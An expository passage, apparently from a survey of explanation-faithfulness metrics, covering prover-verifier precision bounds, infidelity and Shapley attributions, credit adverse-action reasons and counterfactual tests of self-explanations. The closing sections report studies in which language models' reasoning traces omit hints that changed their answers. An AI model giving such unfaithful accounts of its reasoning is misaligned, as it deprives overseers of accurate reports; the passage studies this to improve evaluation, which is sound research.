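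The guarantee concerns precision: among inputs that contain the features Merlin showed, how many have the same label as the original? Let ε_c be the largest share of either class that Arthur gets wrong with Merlin's features, and ε_s the largest share on which Morgana succeeds in misleading Arthur. Both can be measured on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{m}{1-\epsilon_c+m/B}, \qquad m=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

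where *B* is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. If both error rates are 5% and κ, α and *B* all equal 1, precision is at least 90%.

The result assumes two classes and exactly one correct label per input. It also depends on α, which compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does on inputs that contain Merlin's features. A weak Morgana would make a dishonest Merlin look safe, so an auditor needs a Morgana at least as powerful as the developer's Merlin.

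The remaining quantity, κ, is harder to check. Suppose one class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, while the other has six pictures of a single fruit and one of six fish. Each of the six fish appears once in each class, so it doesn't indicate the label. But if Arthur treats any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, only two of the 14 pictures cause errors. Here κ is 6, which would lower the guaranteed precision from 90% to 71% with 5% error rates. Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, also assumes that it is.

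In a test with census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without Morgana's influence, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, which is the same trick as the green and violet nodes. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed the person's sex. Under a larger penalty, Merlin hid it and accuracy fell to 45%. They had removed marital status and relationship from the data because Merlin could have used them as legitimate evidence of sex.

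### Explanations that show everything

On SST2P, GSAT gave almost every word a relevance score close to 1, so its explanations covered the entire text. The Extension Sufficiency Test rejected none of them, because the only graph that contains the whole graph is the original, and the prediction therefore cannot change. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test penalises explanations for omitting relevant parts but not for including irrelevant ones. Merlin could likewise get perfect precision by showing the whole input, so Wäldchen and colleagues limit how many pixels it can select.

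*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines sufficiency and necessity by taking their harmonic mean, so a low value for either lowers the score. This could penalise padding in some tasks, but it would not help with the coloured graphs. Deleting any ten nodes from the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes leaves blue in the majority, so the whole graph and the truthful explanation would both fail a necessity check based on small deletions. Deleting the entire explanation would not distinguish them either, because no red or blue nodes would remain in either case.

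A limit on length rules out highlighting the whole graph, but it can also rule out every faithful explanation. When Azzolin and colleagues restricted DIR to 1% of the nodes, it could highlight only about one node in a graph of 102, far fewer than the 41 needed to establish a blue majority. The network could be accurate only by using some kind of code. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that making SMGNN's length penalty very strong on another dataset reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 81% and made the scores of the edges that mattered less stable. They also cite earlier work in which too weak a penalty left irrelevant edges in the explanation. The right limit depends on how many nodes the network uses, which can vary between graphs and is part of what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

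## Feature attributions scored by squared prediction error

Unlike highlighted words, pixels and nodes, a feature attribution includes numbers, so a metric has specific effects to check. Yeh and colleagues treat these numbers as predictions. Their metric, infidelity, is one of the correspondence metrics from the first section. It changes the input in many ways, uses the attribution to predict how much the output will change each time, and averages the squared errors.

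Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for the input *x*, and let φ be the attribution, a list with one number per feature. A random perturbation *I* turns the input into *x* − *I*. Then

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where *I*ᵀφ is the predicted fall in the output and the square bracket is the actual fall. Lower is better.

In the lending example, 1 stands for the refused applicant's value of a feature and 0 for the typical approved applicant's value. A perturbation that replaces debt and income has a 1 for those two features and a 0 for the others, so the predicted fall in the score is the sum of their attributions. An attribution that gives debt 0.7 and everything else zero predicts that replacing debt alone will lower the score by 0.7. The score does not change, so the squared error is 0.49.

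### The best attribution

Write Δ for the actual fall, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*). Multiplying out the square gives

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\phi^\top M\phi-2\phi^\top b+\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2],\qquad M=\mathbb{E}[II^\top],\quad b=\mathbb{E}[I\Delta]$$

*M* is the second-moment matrix of the perturbations, and it records how much the metric changes each feature and each pair of features together. Setting the slope to zero gives *M*φ = *b*. If *M* has an inverse, the only solution is φ\* = *M*⁻¹*b*, the form in which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, state the optimum. It is an ordinary least-squares regression of the changes in output on the perturbations. Substituting it back gives

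$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\text{INFD}(\phi^*)+(\phi-\phi^*)^\top M(\phi-\phi^*)$$

This has the same form as the forecaster's penalty of 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)². The first term is the error that even the best attribution makes. The forecaster's came from the uncertainty of the weather. The model here is deterministic, but some error remains because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce everything the model does. The second term is a squared distance, scaled in each direction by *M*. Infidelity is therefore order-sensitive along any straight line to the optimum, and moving an attribution halfway there cuts its excess error to a quarter.

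The optimum is unique exactly when *M* has an inverse. If it has none, some non-zero list of numbers *v* satisfies *Mv* = 0, so the average of (*I*ᵀ*v*)² is zero. Adding *v* to an attribution then changes none of its predictions on the tested inputs, so its infidelity stays the same. Suppose the metric always replaces all four features of the loan application at once, which lowers the model's score by 0.8. An attribution that gives 0.8 to the postcode and zero to everything else then has an infidelity of zero, even though the model ignores the postcode.

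Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse or adding a small amount to the diagonal of *M* in such cases. Wang and colleagues found *M* so close to singular on graph data that they had to discard the directions in which the perturbations hardly varied. These fixes select one attribution by convention, since other attributions score just as well on the metric.

When the matrix is nearly singular, an attribution that hides discrimination can score well. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a credit model that gives everyone from one ethnic group a low score. Most people in the group also have low incomes, so a local approximation can fit the model well using income alone, which makes the model look unbiased. Suppose that group membership moves the score by 0.4 and income has no effect. If a metric changes both features together in 98% of comparisons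 and each one alone in 1%, an attribution that assigns the full 0.4 to income has an infidelity of 0.0032, compared with 0.158 for an attribution of all zeros. The correct attribution scores zero, but the false one achieves 98% of that improvement. Potyka and colleagues point out that drawing the changed inputs from real data avoids unfamiliar inputs but makes this problem worse.

### AND and OR

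The comparison distribution matters even when the optimum is unique. For example, the models AND and OR each take two features that are either 0 or 1. AND returns 1 only if both features are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. Both models return 1 for the input (1, 1). Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Removal | Fall in AND | Fall in OR |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 0 |
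| Second feature only | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the metric tests the three removals equally often. The two features play the same role, so the best attribution gives both the same value *a*. For AND, the squared errors add up to 2(1 − *a*)² + (1 − 2*a*)², which is smallest at *a* = 2/3. For OR, they add up to 2*a*² + (1 − 2*a*)², which is smallest at *a* = 1/3. If the metric removes only one feature at a time, the best attributions are (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR, both with zero error.

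Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average each feature's effect over all possible orders of removing the features. In AND, the first removal causes the whole drop of 1 in the output, and in OR, the second does. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both models get attributions of (1/2, 1/2).

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Infidelity, all three removals equally often | (2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |
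| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Infidelity can produce all three rows. If the metric removes both features together with probability *w* and otherwise removes one at random, the best value is (1 + *w*)/(1 + 3*w*) for AND and 2*w*/(1 + 3*w*) for OR. As *w* approaches 1, both approach 1/2. (At exactly 1 the matrix is singular, and any two numbers that add up to 1 are optimal.)

Squared error elicits a mean when the report is a single number. Here it elicits a set of regression coefficients, which depend on the comparisons, so each row of the table correctly answers a different question. Someone who can change only one feature should want the first row, because changing either feature lowers AND to 0 but has no effect on OR. The Shapley values are useless for that decision because they are (1/2, 1/2) for both models. A stricter score would not help, because a score can only induce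 the explainer to report the true value of a property, and those are already the true Shapley values.

The middle row has a similar limitation. The attribution (1/3, 1/3) is best both for OR and for a model in which each feature adds 1/3 to the output. The minimum infidelity is 1/9 for OR and zero for the additive model, so reporting it alongside the attribution would distinguish the two.

Correcting one number in an attribution can also worsen its infidelity score, so the metric is not componentwise order-sensitive. For AND, with all three removals equally likely, the attribution (1, 1/2) has an excess error of 0.056. Changing the second number to its best value of 2/3 raises the excess to 0.074, because the two numbers' errors had partly cancelled when both features were removed.

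With more features, the best attribution can give weight to a feature that the model ignores. For the lending model, if the metric tests all 15 non-empty sets of features equally often, the best attribution is 0.28 for debt, 0.28 for credit history, 0.03 for income and −0.07 for the postcode, which the model ignores. The negative number offsets some of the error from treating debt and history as separate effects, but an applicant would take it to mean that the postcode had helped. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.1 and 0, and they are always zero for an ignored feature.

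### LIME and Shapley values as regressions

Several popular attribution methods already minimise a squared error of this kind. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods fit a linear model to the original model, and differ only in which changed inputs they use and how they measure the error.

Three of the eight switch features on and off and use squared error. Occlusion considers one feature at a time. LIME uses many combinations and gives more weight to those close to the original input. KernelSHAP, which computes Shapley values by regression, weights each set *D* of replaced features by

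$$\kappa(D)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

where *m* is the number of features and |*D*| is the number replaced. With four features, each set of one or three gets twice the weight of each set of two. The formula gives infinite weight to replacing everything, which forces the attributions to add up to the total change in output. This is why the AND and OR attributions approached the Shapley values as *w* approached 1.

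The other methods use small continuous changes or scale the whole input towards zero. For example, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient when features are perturbed one at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero.

The methods disagree largely because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

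Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the chosen form can have over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least *d*. This follows from the definition of *d*, since every explanation has an error of at least *d* on some input, and any neighbourhood that includes that input will do.

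In the AND example, if the attribution is (*a*, *b*), the errors on the three removals are 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and *a* + *b* − 1. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. The attribution (1, 1) is perfect for single removals and off by 1 for the joint removal. The theorem does not apply to a linear model, because *d* is then zero. It also does not guarantee that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone.

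Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important, and counted a small change in the prediction as a good result. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of it, were best. The choice of perturbation therefore partly determines which method scores best.

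Yeh and colleagues used this freedom in a small study with people. They trained two image classifiers to tell birds from frogs. Each input had a picture in one half and a caption in the other, and one classifier relied on the picture while the other relied on the caption. Sixteen people judged from explanations which half the classifier had used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity for removing either half, compared with 47% to 53% for three existing methods. The perturbations matched the question people had to answer, which probably explains much of the advantage.

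### Correlation instead of squared error

Yeh and colleagues developed infidelity by replacing the correlation in an earlier measure with squared error. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) later returned to correlation with a metric called faithfulness correlation. An evaluator repeatedly picks a random set of features of a fixed size, replaces them with baseline values, and records the fall in the output and the sum of the features' attributions. The score is the correlation between the two.

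Multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number does not change the correlation, so attributions that overstate every effect a thousandfold get the same score as accurate ones. Adding a constant to every attribution does not change it either, because the sets have a fixed size.

In the lending example, an attribution of 0.1 for income and zero for the other features exactly predicts the effect of replacing any single feature, so its correlation is 1. An attribution of 6 for income and 5 for each of the others, including the postcode, also has a correlation of 1, but its infidelity is about 27, while the first attribution's is zero. Subtracting a constant from every attribution can also turn positive values negative without changing the correlation, so a harmful feature would appear to the applicant to have helped.

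Faithfulness correlation is therefore suitable only for explanations that are not meant to give the size or sign of an effect. Even then, whether an explanation gets a perfect correlation depends on which sets of features the evaluator replaces, as with a perfect infidelity score.

All the scores in this section also assume that the model handles the test perturbations the same way it handles real inputs, which is not true of a wrapped model like the one Slack and colleagues built in 2020.

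### What SHAP cannot reveal about nearby inputs

AND and OR share their Shapley values, but they could be a rare coincidence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such coincidences are everywhere once the models are flexible enough. They consider attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
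- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a certain distance of its current value. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over that range and somewhat beyond it, and that the baseline includes some values just outside the range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour being studied, inside the range, with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet both conditions.

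Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour near the input and gets that number as its attribution. This is because a complete attribution depends on the baseline. Altering the model far from the input changes the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

A one-feature example shows the problem. An applicant earns 30,000, and the baseline income is 60,000. In model A, the risk score falls steadily from 0.8 at 30,000 to 0.3 at 60,000. In model B, it rises from 0.8 at 30,000 to 0.9 at 35,000, then falls to 0.3 at 60,000. Because income is the only feature, every complete and linear method gives it an attribution of 0.5 in both models. But earning 2,000 more would lower the applicant's score in model A and raise it in model B.

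Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on statistical tests. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two claims, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first claim is true, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second claim is true, that the user rejects the first. The theorem says that

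$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

which is what the user could achieve by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to the question of whether the output depends on the feature at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

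This worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to answer these two questions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the models were simple and the questions were about small changes. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

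The infidelity metric would not have exposed the problem, because Shapley values minimize it under the right weights. The attribution correctly describes a property that does not answer the user's question.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem makes a different claim, since SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove such a conflict, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Because that result also requires stability, it does not rule out a faithful account of one particular model.

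The way round Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is to state the question and then query the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. A test that tries *n* random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

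With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. A developer can run that many, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank cannot.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. SHAP fails this test for decision trees in general but passes it for shallow trees. They recommend that developers disclose how simple or smooth the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Without such information, they consider the explanations meaningless. That seems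 too strong, since an attribution can rule out many models without making the remaining set less complex. Still, their remedies would give applicants who cannot query the model something they could check.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to examine what a faithfulness metric should measure. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs the notices, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

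Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this selects the same reasons as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation that uses the KernelSHAP weights, so a regulator who used that metric would always give the bank's choice the highest score.

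They give an example of what can go wrong, in which the scores are log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing close to one's credit limits) add 4, but only if the applicant has both. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method credits history and utilisation with 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

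As in the AND example, both factors are needed to add the 4. If either were enough, as in OR, the Shapley method would give the same two reasons, even though correcting history or utilisation alone would not remove the 4.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not an obvious improvement:

| How to choose two reasons | Reasons named | Fall if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
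| Largest Shapley values | Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects of a single correction | History and utilisation | 4 |
| Largest effect of correcting a pair | Delinquency and either history or utilisation | 7 |

The second method names both interacting factors, although correcting one makes correcting the other pointless. The third is the most useful for someone who can correct two things, but it has to leave out either history or utilisation, even though both played the same part in the refusal. Regulation B does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason, so that choice would need a defence too.

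The choice of reference profile also affects the reasons. The bank's researchers illustrate their method with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile for every factor, although the method allows other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of qualifying. Similarly, one example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark.

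They find no comparable support for the Shapley weights. These weights split a joint effect to avoid counting it twice, which would be a good reason to use them if "principal" meant having the largest share of responsibility for the difference in scores. But Regulation B does not define it that way, and one purpose of the notices is to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances next time. A bank that uses the Shapley method would have to justify why it ranks reasons by share of responsibility when applicants need to know what to fix.

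## Checking whether a self-explanation mentions what changed the answer

A metric can check an attribution's numerical predictions, but a self-explanation is ordinary prose and rarely states how much anything mattered. In most tests of self-explanations, researchers therefore change the input and, if the model's answer changes too, check only whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

### The counterfactual test

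The counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) inserts words into a model's input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit playing an instrument, then judges how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to the text. It answers "neutral", since the man may or may not be tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", and the model explains that "A man is not a tall person." The explanation does not mention "blue", so the test marks it as unfaithful.

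To choose the words, they tried random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and also trained a second network, the editor, to insert words that change the answer. Using both methods across four model designs, they found at least one word that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation for 31–37% of sentence pairs like the one above, and for 49–59% of a set of commonsense questions.

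These percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers try, since each one is another chance to find an unfaithful explanation. Atanasova and colleagues warn against treating them as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The percentages also depend on the kind of word inserted. Explanations usually omitted words that changed the answer more often when those words were random than when they came from the editor (60% against 46% for one model on the sentence pairs), perhaps because the random words were rare in the training data.

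Suppose researchers make 100 insertions and 20 of them change the answer. The table compares five ways of explaining the answers. The last column gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which here are whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation names it.

| Explanation | Names, of the 20 that changed the answer | Names, of the other 80 | Unfaithful on the counterfactual test | Phi |
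|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names exactly the right words | 20 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Repeats the whole input | 20 | 80 | 0% | undefined |
| Names most of the right words | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Names half the words at random | 10 | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| Names nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |

An explanation that repeats the input earns a perfect score because the test doesn't count the 80 insertions that left the answer unchanged. The third explanation is much more informative, but it scores worse than the copy.

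Atanasova and colleagues built a second test, which constructs a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. This test resembles sufficiency for highlighted words and has the same weakness. For sentence pairs, it extracts X and Y from explanations such as "X is the same as Y", so an explanation that used the original sentences as X and Y would reproduce the original input.

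*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the counterfactual test to compare methods of improving explanations, and checks for the inserted word by matching strings. A method that only made explanations repeat more of the question would appear to improve faithfulness on this test.

### Correlating mentions with influence

Siegel and colleagues replaced the percentage with a correlation, so explanations score well only if they mention influential words more often than other words. They also stopped treating influence as all or nothing. The original test counts a word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% if that changes the top answer, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. Their correlational counterfactual test measures influence by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities.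 For example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" made Llama 2, a language model, much more likely to label a text as contradicting "The horses are scrawny" (a distance of 0.7), and its explanation mentioned that the horses were joyous.

The two tests ranked the datasets differently. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the counterfactual test | Correlation between influence and mentions |
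|---|---|---|
| ECQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most of the inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

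*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* extended the comparison to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. It introduced a simpler test that uses the phi coefficient and needs only the model's answers, which helps with proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable. Across the experiments, phi accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational test, while the counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

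The study also defines gameability as the score that a model can reach when its mentions are statistically independent of the words' influence. By this definition, a model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test, but only zero on the correlational ones. (If an explanation names every word or none, the formula divides zero by zero, so evaluators have to decide in advance to count that as zero.)

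This is an improvement, but the definition excludes only explanations that have no connection to influence. Suppose an explainer names whichever inserted words seem relevant to the question, as a person might when justifying someone else's answer. Relevant words are more likely to change the answer, so the correlation would be positive even if the explainer knew nothing about how the model works. The study acknowledges a similar problem on commonsense tasks, where a competent model that gives reasons people find plausible may appear faithful because those reasons also happen to lead to the right answer.

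### Verbosity and rare changes

To study the effect of length, the researchers asked the models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". The correlational tests scored the concise ones higher, largely because random insertions rarely change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger models.

To see why this matters, let *h* be the share of influential words that an explanation names, *i* the share of other words that it names, and π the share of insertions that are influential. Then

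$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,(h-i)}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}},\qquad m=\pi h+(1-\pi)i$$

where *m* is the share of all inserted words that the explanation names. The table applies this to two styles of explanation:

| Style | Influential words named | Other words named | Phi if 20% of insertions change the answer | Phi if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Briefer | 50% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

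The explanations in each row behave the same way in both columns, but the ranking of the rows reverses from one column to the other. When influential words are rare, mentioning even 5% of the words that had no influence produces far more false alarms than correct mentions. The evaluator's choice of which words to insert therefore determines which style of explanation looks more faithful.

The study's remedy is a score called F-AUROC, which is the area under the curve formed by plotting *h* against *i* for each length instruction and joining the points. The score ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones, and does not depend on how often insertions change the answer. Taken alone, the fuller style above would score 0.875 and the briefer style 0.745. A model that could produce either on request would score 0.88. F-AUROC therefore measures a model's ability across a range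 of lengths, although a user receives only one explanation.

F-AUROC rose with model size within each family, and all the metrics rose with accuracy on the task, but they all miss several kinds of error. The test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so an explanation could be accurate about those and wrong about everything else. It also misses redundant reasons, because if a text already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting another changes nothing. Mentions are detected by string matching, so "the word 'joyous' is irrelevant" counts as a mention of "joyous", while a synonym does not. The researchers tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

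### The cost of an unnecessary mention

Naming a word amounts to a yes-or-no report that it changed the answer. Suppose a test charges *a* for omitting a word that changed the answer and *b* for naming one that did not. An explainer who thinks that a word changed the answer with probability *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b* for naming it and *pa* for leaving it out. Naming it is better when

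$$p>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

The relative penalties for the two errors therefore set the threshold for answering yes. The counterfactual test does not penalize unnecessary mentions, so its threshold is zero and an explanation can safely name every word. In scoring-rule terms, the test is proper but not strictly proper, because a copy of the input scores as well as a truthful explanation.

Any positive penalty for unnecessary mentions breaks this tie. In the first table, the third explanation names 20 words, of which 80% changed the answer, and leaves out 80, of which 5% did. It therefore does better than the copy and the empty explanation at any threshold between 5% and 80%, so the penalty for an unnecessary mention can be anywhere from 1/19 of the penalty for an omission to four times that penalty. Below this range the copy does best, and above it the empty explanation does.

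Weighting both errors equally can favor explanations that name nothing. If only 1.4% of insertions change the answer, an explanation that names none of them is right about 98.6% of them. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the threshold at the share of insertions that change the answer. The copy and the empty explanation then get the same score, and explanations can be ranked by *h* − *i*, which is 0.75 for the fuller style above and 0.49 for the briefer one. Correlation also sets a threshold, but it depends on how influence is distributed in the test data, so the evaluator does not choose it directly.

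I think the threshold should depend on who will use the explanation. An auditor looking for signs that a bank used race would accept many unnecessary mentions to avoid one omission, but an applicant who can correct only one or two things would want fewer unnecessary mentions, even at the risk of an omission.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the self-explanation shows only whether a word's effect is above or below it, just as accuracy treats forecasts of 0.51 and 1.0 the same. Naming a word also doesn't show which answer it favoured.

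### Hints in the question

Tests of reasoning traces often use a hint instead of an inserted word. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). This made models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their traces almost never mentioned the pattern.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. For cases where a model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, they measured how often it acknowledged using the hint in its reasoning trace. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

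*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test in which DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. The rate also varies greatly with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its overall rate would be about 85% if nine in ten of the hints that changed an answer were harmful, but about 11% if nine in ten were helpful. An average disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of hints.

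Like the counterfactual test, the disclosure rate covers only cases where the answer changed. Suppose hints change a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model ends every trace with "The question contained a hint, which influenced my answer." Its disclosure rate is 100%, although the statement is false for the other 800 questions.

To detect false reports of hint use, researchers need to know what the model answers without the hint and count a report as an error when the hint didn't change the answer. Counting only the reports made when the model chose a different option from the hinted one isn't enough, because a model could report a hint whenever its answer agrees with it. If such a model would have chosen the hinted option anyway on 250 of the other 800 questions, it would make 250 false reports, and this check would find none of them.

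Random variation can lower even a truthful model's disclosure rate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that even removing a comma can change its answer. Suppose that 13% of answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is present, but 3% would have switched on a second run without it. Almost a quarter of the apparent effects would be due to chance, and a perfectly truthful model would have a disclosure rate of about 77%. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* reduced this problem by having models always choose the most likely next word, but that does not remove their sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

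### When models stop following hints

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests have a "vanishing signal" problem. They work only if the hint changes the answer, and more capable models are harder to mislead. If hints change 20% of answers to 1,000 questions, researchers have 200 traces to examine, and a measured disclosure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If hints change 2% of answers, researchers have only 20 traces, and the margin is about 22 points. The few remaining cases may also be unusual.

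Some scores count unchanged answers as successes, which hides the problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses such a score, equal to one minus the share of all examples in which the answer changed and the explanation omitted the reason. If 1.4% of answers change, a model that never explains anything scores 0.986. The paper warns that its score can saturate this way and also reports the share of changed answers whose explanations mention the reason.

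Anthropic concluded in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes. That paper proposes Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much a model's explanations help a reader predict its answers to related questions.

Hint tests may remain useful, though. A capable model might still follow a hint if it has good reason to trust the source, and it would still be worth knowing whether the model admits this. Models can also be influenced without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that ordinary questions can reveal systematic biases that the traces do not mention, as well as clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models did better than others but still made these errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*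 predicts that tests for reasoning errors will also become uninformative.

Another objection is that a trace can omit the hint and still describe the reasoning accurately. A hint that points to option B might make the model examine B more carefully and find a good argument for it. The trace would then include the argument that led to the answer, but not the reason the model examined B more carefully. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word could similarly shift a model's attention to other parts of the text. They expect such cases to be rare, and think the explanation should mention the word anyway because inserting it changed the answer.

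This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what would change the answer, since a trace that leaves out the hint gives no sign that the model would have answered differently without it. But the omission alone does not show that the model made up the argument in the trace. (Editing the trace to see whether the answer changes tests a different claim, that the answer depends on what the model wrote.)

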